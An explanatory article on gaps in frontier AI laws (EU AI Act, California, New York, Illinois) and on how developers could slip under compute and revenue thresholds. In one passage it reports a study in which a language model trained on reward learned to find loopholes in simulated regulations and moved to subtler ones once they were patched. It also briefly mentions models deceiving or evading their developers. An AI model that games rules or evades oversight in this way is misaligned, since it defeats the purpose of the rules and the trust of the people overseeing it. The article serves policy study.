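# How gaps and ambiguities in frontier AI rules are exploited

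## Which rules apply to frontier AI, and where are they incomplete?

Frontier AI rules are laws that put safety, disclosure and reporting duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union's AI Act has applied to such models since August 2025. California enacted its own law in September 2025, New York later that year, and Illinois in July 2026.

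Each of these laws is incomplete in ways that developers, their allies and governments can use to avoid, postpone or weaken legal duties. Some of this conduct is documented and some is only predicted, but judging either requires knowing what the laws demand.

### Training compute and compute thresholds

All four laws start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) operations, or 9 × 10^25.

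A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 operations and the three states' threshold is 10^26, so the model in this example would fall into the EU's strictest category and under none of the state laws. If its developer then used another 2 × 10^25 operations to improve it, the total would pass 10^26 and the state duties would begin, because the state statutes add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to the original run.

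Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can work it out before training starts. The two thresholds differ in legal force as well as size. In the EU, a model above 10^25 is presumed to be highly capable, and the European Commission can also place a model below that figure in the same category. California, New York and Illinois wrote 10^26 into the definition of a frontier model. A model below that figure is not a frontier model there, however capable, and no official has the power under these statutes to designate it as one.

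### The EU AI Act

Much of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Its duties apply to the provider, the company that places a model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts downloads, cloud services and access through a programming interface as ways of placing a model on the market. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train.

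*Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, requires every such provider to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public must do only the last two.

That exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, these are models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of these models must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and protect the model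 against cyberattack. Most of these providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can use to show that they comply.

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. If it finds that a provider acted intentionally or negligently, it can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's text of *Article 101*. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for a year. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the amended articles in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional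 provisions*.

### The three state laws

The state laws share most of their wording. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them and describes legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, thinks the states coordinated, with California supplying the transparency rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois an audit.

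California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

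Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of risk from using their models inside the company. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments.

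"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

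Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

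New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which lawmakers amended heavily after passing it, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its current version, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions and most of its duties. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did, a much shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can write further rules. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and renew it every two years. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

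Illinois copied the 72-hour deadline and the penalties, and added an audit requirement that neither of the others has. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

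| Law | Who is covered | Main things to publish or report | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Summary of training content; for systemic-risk models also notification and incidents | European Commission (AI Office) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |
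| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework; transparency reports; incidents within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; ownership statement | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services for ownership statements | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027 |
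| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney General; state emergency management agency for ownership statements | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

State penalties are much smaller than the EU's. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under the state laws, with revenue just over $500 million. The EU maximum is at least fifteen times that $1 million and grows with the company. The main penalty clauses in all three states also name only large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but those clauses set no penalty for failing to do so.

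### Federal law, the United Kingdom and China

By October 2026 the US Congress had passed no frontier AI statute. A bipartisan draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would write much of the states' approach into federal law and displace certain state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). An executive order offers developers a voluntary standard, and the federal government has also opposed the state laws. There is a serious case for one national law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a comment on a Senate proposal, argues that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing, and that a federal framework is worth having only if it replaces the patchwork. For now, the three state statutes are a de facto national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts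 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), because developers of advanced models operate in those states and across the country.

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. The government's AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to share. Since 2023, China has regulated generative AI services offered to the public. It requires security assessments and registration for services that could sway public opinion, but these rules contain no compute threshold.

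### Three kinds of gap

When a standard is missing, companies have a duty but no agreed way to meet it. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which are European technical documents, and companies that follow them are presumed to comply. For general-purpose models, Article 53 lets providers rely on voluntary codes of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". Providers can instead propose another adequate means of compliance and wait for the Commission to assess it.

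A rule with a vague definition imposes a duty that can honestly be read in more than one way. All three states require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but none defines the phrase. Instead, each large developer must explain in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to count. A company that retrains a released model to write better software must decide for itself whether that is a substantial modification, and two careful companies could reach different answers.

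The RAISE Act has a clear jurisdictional limit, applying only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that trained a model in Texas and used it only there would have no obligations under the act. The limit hardly matters for a product sold across the country, since New Yorkers will use it, but it matters more for a model that a company keeps for internal use.

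### Why young laws have so many gaps

AI changes faster than legislatures can update the law, so even a good definition of "frontier" will become outdated. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that a definition that is too broad burdens fairly harmless models, while one that is too narrow misses dangerous ones. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself through secondary legislation, and is reviewing it.

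Compromise explains some of the other gaps. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, and SB 53 is the state's second attempt at such a law (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). In New York, late negotiations replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Small differences in wording can still matter. California expects summaries of internal risk assessments every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. New York's duty is nearly the same, but the state office must agree to the schedule, so only New York can refuse a slow timetable.

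Regulators also depend on the companies for information. A developer counts its own training compute, tests its own models and is usually the first to know that something has gone wrong. SB 53 lets it redact parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These are sound reasons, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous, but outsiders have little means of checking whether a redaction was necessary. The Illinois audit partly addresses this problem because the auditor sees the unredacted documents. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state receives the report with redactions.

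The AI Office has stronger formal powers. It can demand information, request access to a model for testing, and have a model withdrawn from the market. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, however, the office's first choice is private technical talks with providers, and it reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Staff numbers may be part of the reason. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget too small and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

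## When does using a gap count as exploiting it?

A start-up with $100 million in revenue can train a frontier model in California without publishing a safety framework, because its revenue is below SB 53's $500 million limit. The start-up is not exploiting a gap, since legislators set the limit to spare smaller companies. A large developer might try to get under the same limit by moving its model into a small subsidiary, but the drafters blocked this by counting affiliates' revenue too.

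If they had not done so, the subsidiary would have been a case of avoision, conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The word blends "avoidance" and "evasion", and economists used it in the title of a 1979 book, *Tax Avoision*. According to Private Client Tax's *Tax Avoidance*, the economists saw no economic distinction between avoiding and evading tax, but did not question the legal one.

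### What avoision is not

The Tax Policy Center, a US research group, describes tax evasion as the intentional violation of a known legal duty. Ordinary compliance includes taking a benefit the legislature meant to give. TaxWatch's *What is Tax Avoidance?* gives the example of British savers who put up to £20,000 a year into tax-free accounts. Parliament created the accounts for this use, though critics may think them too generous to the wealthy.

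Companies and regulators can also disagree in good faith about what a rule means. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on the AI Act, argues that lawmakers cannot remove all legal uncertainty in advance, and that some of it is useful because it gives regulators and companies room to work out what abstract requirements mean in practice.

Open lobbying differs from avoision because a company that lobbies asks lawmakers to change a rule, and they can refuse. With avoision, the rule stays in place but loses its effect without anyone's agreement.

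| Conduct | Within the letter of the law? | Against its purpose? | Hypothetical example under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | Yes | A developer hides an incident that it must report |
| Ordinary compliance | Yes | No | A small developer publishes no safety framework |
| Good-faith disagreement | Unsettled | Unsettled | Two developers differ on whether a retrained model is "substantially modified" |
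| Avoision | Yes | Yes | A developer splits one big update into many small ones so that none seems substantial |
| Open lobbying | Yes | Seeks to change the law itself | A developer asks legislators to raise the compute threshold |

### Three conditions

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) apply the concept to the EU AI Act in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They count conduct as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against the Act's intent in some way, and makes economic sense for the company.

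The economic condition helps rule out unrealistic tactics, since companies rarely bother with a workaround that gains them nothing. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or raise development costs by as much as 17%. But €400,000 would hardly matter to a company that spends hundreds of millions on a single model. Frontier developers probably gain more from saving time, keeping information secret and avoiding outside scrutiny.

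This behaviour doesn't require bad character. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes it as a rational response to rules that become more burdensome as assessed risk rises. Such rules give companies a reason to reduce their formal exposure instead of the harm they might do, for example by moving a function to another organisation or country. The paper argues from incentives and does not document what AI companies have done.

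### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sort the possible strategies into three tiers, according to how much of the Act a company escapes.

In the scope tier, the company tries to stay outside the Act. The Act covers a foreign provider if people use its system's output in the EU. A company could run its model outside the EU and show the output to an employee there, who then decides about a European customer. It could then argue that only a human decision had entered the EU. The customer might be no safer, because people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice. The drafters partly foresaw this, and a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) extends the rules to output intended for use in the EU.

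*Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) describes a historical parallel from farming. The EU regulated crops altered by recombinant DNA techniques so strictly that seed companies turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which change genes at random. The resulting crops escaped almost all of the regulation, although Burk sees no sign that they are safer.

A company in the exemptions tier accepts that the Act covers AI like its own but claims an exemption. The Act exempts models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", and this exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. A company could label work aimed at the market as research, build up patents and staff, and comply only once it starts selling. Yew and colleagues see similar openings in the exemption for open-source models. As a precedent for using exemptions this way, they cite Japan, which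 killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules.

In the categories tier, the company accepts that the Act applies but aims for lighter duties. Education is a high-risk use under the Act, with heavier duties than those for general-purpose models. A company could therefore present a teaching product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. Yew and colleagues suggest that this may already be happening, and point to education offerings from Google and Anthropic. But those companies' models do have many uses, so the marketing alone is poor evidence that they want to escape the high-risk rules. Keeping a capable model under the compute threshold also belongs in this tier.

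Nearly all of this is hypothesis. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documentation of avoision under the Act, as expected for a paper published in June 2025, before the duties on general-purpose models began. They rely instead on precedents from other industries, so their argument depends on those precedents being right.

### The PT Cruiser and the Transit Connect

Yew and colleagues seem to have mistakenly combined two vehicles, Chrysler's PT Cruiser and a Ford van, in one precedent. They describe a Chrysler vehicle that counted as a truck under environmental rules and as a passenger car for import tax, and whose rear seats were torn out after import.

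The PT Cruiser was a small car built on the platform of the Dodge Neon. US fuel-economy rules required each manufacturer's cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon, but its light trucks only 20.7. Chrysler gave the PT Cruiser a flat rear floor and removable back seats, which was enough for regulators to accept it as a truck, according to CBS News' *Cars, Trucks And Cheating*. *Chrysler plans to get some mileage out of its PT Cruiser* (Maynard, 2000) reported that the Environmental Protection Agency still held it to the emissions standards for cars.

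Classifying the PT Cruiser as a truck benefited its maker financially because the standard applied to the fleet's average. At about 27 miles per gallon, the PT Cruiser fell just short of the car standard but was far above the truck standard. As a truck, it raised the average of a fleet full of SUVs, some of which got only 15. The fine for missing the standard was $5.50 per truck for every tenth of a mile per gallon, so a maker whose fleet fell short by one mile per gallon would owe $55 for every truck.

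Classifying the PT Cruiser as a truck meets all three conditions. Regulators accepted the classification, and Chrysler gained from it. The Autopian, a motoring site, explains that the truck category existed to avoid penalising work vehicles. The PT Cruiser was not a work vehicle. The site also quotes a Chrysler spokesman who in 2002 called the fuel-economy rules the "primary advantage" of truck status. Regulators eventually closed the gap with new rules under which the same car would no longer count as a truck, according to WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate*.

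The vans with removable seats in the import case were Ford Transit Connects. The Federal Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019) describes how Ford shipped them from Turkey with cheap rear seats and declared them as passenger vehicles, which carried a duty of 2.5% instead of 25%. On a van worth $20,000, that is $500 instead of $5,000. While the vans were still at the port, contractors removed the seats and threw them away.

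A trial court accepted this in 2017 as legitimate tariff engineering, the practice of designing goods to fit a category with a lower duty. The appeal judges reversed the decision in 2019, drawing on Ford's own records, including a contract to discard every rear seat. Ford had signed that contract before anyone ordered or built the vans. The judges called the seats a sham, but they did not outlaw tariff engineering (Customs Law, *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case*, 2019).

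Ford had a court ruling in its favour for two years, then lost it. Whether conduct is lawful can remain uncertain until a court decides, as Tax Justice Network's *Tax avoidance and tax evasion* says of tax schemes in general. Yew and colleagues accept that courts may reject some of the readings of the AI Act that their strategies depend on.

### Loopholes as software vulnerabilities

The idea of searching a law for weak points comes from computer security. Schneier (2023), in *Everything Is Hackable*, compares the tax code to computer code, with loopholes as vulnerabilities, avoidance strategies as exploits, and accountants and tax lawyers as hackers. He defines a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither expected nor wanted.

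Hacks in this sense are not always bad. Ice hockey kept the curved stick because it made the game more exciting, while Formula One banned six-wheeled cars in 1983. Burk argues that some loopholes in regulation can also be beneficial. Patent law, for instance, encourages competitors to invent around a patent, and sometimes they invent something better. Similarly, a developer that found a safer way to build a model while trying to escape a rule would benefit the public.

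The comparison is limited because a computer runs code as written, whereas judges can consider what a rear seat is for, as the Ford case shows. Exploiting a legal loophole is therefore riskier than exploiting a bug, because a court may later decide that the loophole never existed.

Finding loopholes, however, is getting easier. For *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations whose loopholes had later been closed. They removed the fixes and trained a language model by rewarding good outcomes under the rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. It rediscovered about 61% of the known loopholes. Without that training, the same model found about 54% when the researchers sampled many answers, so much of the ability was already there, perhaps because its earlier training data covered the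 historical cases. When the researchers patched a loophole, training pushed the model towards subtler ones. These simulations are not evidence that any company has used AI in this way against an AI law.

### Hard cases

Suppose the developer that retrained its released model to write better software sees two plausible readings of "substantially modified" and picks the one that spares it a new transparency report. That choice alone does not make this avoision. If the model's dangerous abilities are about the same as before, the public would learn little from a new report, and either reading serves the law's purpose. But if the company's own tests showed that the model had become much better at cyberattacks, avoiding the report would conceal what it is meant to reveal. The company also has a weak claim to good faith if it tells customers that the update is a major advance but tells the state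 that it is minor.

Withholding a product is usually not avoision. A company that keeps a model out of the EU saves the cost of compliance, but people there are also less exposed to the risks of using it. Losing the product doesn't further the Act's aim of promoting AI, but the Act does not oblige foreign companies to sell. The answer changes if the company keeps its European business by another route, such as the employee abroad who passes on the model's advice. It may also change if the company withholds a model from the public but uses it heavily internally, because some of the risks remain.

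Exploitation is hardest to identify when a law has mixed purposes. In such a law, the purpose of the particular clause is a better guide than the purpose of the whole. The AI Act's opening recital, for example, commits it both to supporting innovation and to protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Yew and colleagues argue that a company undermines the Act if it uses the research exemption and keeps its findings secret. But they concede that the Act does not tie the exemption to openness, and a company could fairly answer that private research is innovation too. Secrecy alone is therefore a weak case of avoision. Product development under a research label is a much stronger case, and may even break the Act outright, because the exemption covers only work whose sole purpose is research.

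### Does a legislature have an intention?

Some would object to judging the use of a gap by the rule's purpose. Hundreds of legislators vote for a bill for different reasons, and the wording is the only thing they all voted on. One may support a threshold because it is strict and another because it is lenient. New York's lawmakers also rewrote much of the RAISE Act after passing it, so it is not obvious whose intentions should count. Judging by purpose may also be unfair, since a company needs to know its duties before it acts and cannot obey a purpose that its critics supply afterwards.

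The best reply is that there is often public evidence of a law's purpose, in recitals, legislative findings and the plain reason for an exception. Tax Justice Network's *Tax avoidance* cites a definition presented in the House of Lords, under which avoidance defeats "the evident intention of Parliament". By that definition, the charge of avoision fails if the law's purpose is not evident. Tax Policy Associates, a British group, considers a similar test a workable rule of thumb, though not a legal definition, and says most advisers, academics and the tax authority share it. The fairness argument is a strong reason not to punish companies for breaching an unwritten purpose, but a much weaker reason not to describe what they did.

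### Documented, alleged and predicted

Exploitation is documented when the conduct is established by a record others can check, such as a company's own statement, an official filing or a court's findings. It is alleged when a regulator, litigant or critic has accused a company but the matter is unsettled. It is predicted when the case rests on incentives, historical parallels or experiments, as it does for most of the strategies Yew and colleagues describe.

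One case can contain more than one of these. The court record documents that Ford imported vans with seats it planned to discard. In 2024 Ford paid $365 million to settle claims that it had misclassified and undervalued the vans, but the Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M* calls those claims "allegations only", with no finding of liability.

A claim that someone used a gap to escape a rule needs evidence of their motive. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but employers decide for themselves whether the rule covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in the first six months. This could mean that employers read the rule narrowly to escape it, that many had never heard of it, or that few used the kind of tool it covers, and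 the count alone does not show which.

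## Can a capable model stay below the compute threshold?

Yes, because a compute threshold measures the compute used to train a model, not what the model can do. The two usually rise together, but several common techniques raise capability while adding little to the compute that is counted. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four of these techniques and examines them under the EU AI Act, California's vetoed SB 1047 and a federal executive order that the White House has since revoked. The paper predates the three state laws, and some of the loopholes it identifies have since closed.

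### Four routes

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text gives it general abilities, and fine-tuning on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples then sharpens them. Because the model has already learned those general abilities, a little more compute can improve it a lot. In three families of models that Pistillo and Villalobos compare, fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the original training compute and could raise test scores considerably, especially on narrow tasks.

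Fine-tuning becomes a legal loophole if a law applies its compute threshold to each training run separately, because a developer could split one large run in two and call the second part fine-tuning. The state laws and the EU add together the compute from such runs, so this gap has largely closed for developers working on their own models.

The states' rule is stricter than the one Pistillo and Villalobos proposed, which would count fine-tuning only if it used more than 15% of the original training compute. That figure comes from a scaling law, a formula relating a model's prediction error to its training compute. They estimated that error must fall by at least 2% for an improvement to stand out from random variation. Under the formula, that takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%. Such a cut-off would exempt the many people who fine-tune models with little compute,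 but it would also let a developer add 10^25 operations to a model at 9.5 × 10^25 without crossing the states' threshold.

A developer can also use an existing model to train a new one. In distillation, a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Those outputs reflect patterns that took enormous computation to extract from raw text, so the student needs less training to reach a given level of performance. Two related techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, use existing AI agents to speed up the training of new ones, and the new agents can outperform the old ones.

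Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing existing models can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, but their evidence is mixed. In one experiment they cite, a kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. In another, the best distilled language models needed 60% less compute, a factor of only 2.5. Some of their other examples show only that a student model was much smaller than its teacher, which does not prove an equal saving in compute. Even so, a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student that falls below the threshold.

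Model expansion enlarges a small trained model by adding parameters. Part of the network is already trained, so the larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch. The studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected report compute savings of 20% to 76%. At a saving of 50%, a model that would otherwise need 1.5 × 10^26 operations needs 7.5 × 10^25 and stays under the states' threshold of 10^26. Stricter accounting cannot fix this, because the saved computation never took place. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^25.

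The remaining way to stay below the threshold is to move computation from training to inference, the use of a trained model. A model can reason at length before it answers, or produce a thousand answers from which software picks the best. In one test of a code-writing model, making ten times as many attempts improved the results about as much as using five times the training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can usually replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 operations per request. With 10^14 per request, it could perform like a model trained with 10^26, even though its training compute is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the states' threshold. The gains from adding more compute per request usually level off beyond that point, except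 in mathematics and coding.

None of the four laws counts this computation towards its threshold. The definitions in the state laws refer only to training, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, says the EU's threshold does not cover inference either. Ansari also argues that capability increasingly comes from scaffolding as well, the surrounding software that gives a model tools and memory. Cost limits the tactic, since a model that needs a thousand times more computation per request makes a poor mass-market product. Cost matters less to a company that wants a few very good answers, for example in its own research.

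### What the laws count

California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model, according to the text published by AGORA. New York's current RAISE Act uses the same words, according to the State Senate's text. Neither definition mentions teacher models or synthetic data (training material generated by a model). The original RAISE Act covered distillation, in wording quoted by the National Law Review, but the 2026 amendments removed that wording.

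The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are much more detailed. As a general rule, providers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". If a provider generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. But the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation "need not be included". The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

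The first of seven principles in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) is that a developer should count everything it spends on a project, including teacher models and abandoned training runs. But it may leave out open resources it obtained free from others, because anyone can use them. It may also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data, so that the count does not discourage safety work.

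The exception for open resources could create a loophole. A developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and restart the compute count at zero. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months.

Their other four principles concern procedure. Developers may use reasonable estimates but must produce an itemised report that others can audit. Regulators should set separate triggers for cost and compute, and update both the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly.

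| Computation spent on | Seven principles | EU guidelines | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training and fine-tuning | Count | Count | Count |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Count | Count | No mention |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Count | Need not count | No mention |
| Experiments with discarded results | Count | Need not count | No mention |
| Safety testing | Exclude if it only reduces risk | Need not count | No mention |
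| Use after release | Outside the count | Outside the count | Outside the count |

Casper and colleagues criticise guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches. They think this would let developers move much of a project's computation into exempt activities. But there is a reasonable case for excluding teacher models. A company may sell a teacher as a product and also use it to make a dozen students. Counting the teacher's full training towards every student's total would count the same computation a dozen times.

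### A worked example

The rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, should count only active parameters, the ones used to process each token. In many large models, these are a fraction of the total. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and adjusting the model afterwards takes about four more. Generating text requires no adjustment, so its multiplier is two.

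Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 5 trillion tokens of training text. A student model with 100 billion active parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens, including those 5 trillion.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Train the teacher | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Generate the synthetic text | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) | 4 × 10^24 |
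| Train the student | 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Student's total without the teacher's training | 1.2 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Student's total with the teacher's training | 1.6 × 10^25 + 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.36 × 10^26 |

The student's total compute exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP but is only 16% of the states' threshold. The student counts as a frontier model under the state laws only if the teacher's training compute is included.

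In the EU, the way compute is counted can determine whether a slightly smaller student crosses the threshold. Training a student with 60 billion active parameters on the same amount of text takes 7.2 × 10^24 operations. Generating the synthetic text brings the total to 1.12 × 10^25, just over the threshold. But the guidelines let providers leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. If the developer published the 5 trillion tokens, the count for the same student would apparently fall back to 7.2 × 10^24.

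The developer's obligations also depend on who makes the student. If the teacher's developer makes it, that company is already a frontier developer under California's SB 53. It must report critical safety incidents involving the teacher and, if its revenue is high enough, publish a safety framework. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for the release of a frontier model, and on the most natural reading the student is not one. The state could argue that the student is a "material modification" of the teacher. This argument is weak if the student started from random values, but stronger if the developer made it by cutting down the teacher's network.

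In its guidelines, the European Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle, and names distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models. On that reading, a teacher model and the student distilled from it could be a single model, and the EU's systemic-risk duties would cover even a tiny student. Yet the annex to the guidelines lets a provider leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. These passages are hard to reconcile, and a provider with a small student could rely on the annex in good faith.

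Now suppose another company, which has never trained a frontier model, trains the student on text it bought through the teacher's paid service. The state laws would apply to this company only if the teacher's training compute counted towards its total. Counting that compute would be hard, because the company may not know how much its supplier used. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) describes the same problem for companies that fine-tune open models. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose the compute used to train its Qwen models. A rule that counts the teacher's compute is therefore much easier to apply to a developer that owns both models than to an outside company.

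### The revenue test

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, most requirements of California's SB 53 apply only to companies that exceed both the compute threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at around $100 million. A start-up could raise that from investors before it has any revenue.

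Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. It could release several frontier models in the meantime.

New York's original test might have covered such a company earlier. It applied to developers that spent more than $5 million on computation for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The 2026 amendments replaced this test with California's revenue test.

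The revenue test can also catch companies that legislators probably did not have in mind. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which has ample revenue and uses Qwen extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, and the compute from the model's original training counted towards the total, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer.

Under the affiliate rule, a developer's revenue includes that of any company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same controlling owner. A start-up could sell a minority stake to a technology giant, train on the giant's computers and distribute its model through the giant's cloud service. The giant's revenue would not count unless it controlled the start-up, and whether it did may be open to dispute.

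New York's law may reach further than California's because its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase missing from California's definitions. The state could argue that two companies that agreed to split the training of a model acted as one developer. The act is not yet in force, so no court has tested this argument.

Casper and colleagues recommend that duties apply when a developer exceeds either a cost or a compute threshold, partly because a developer can lower one while raising the other. SB 53, by contrast, requires a company to publish a safety framework only if it exceeds both a revenue and a compute threshold, so a company can avoid this duty by staying under either one.

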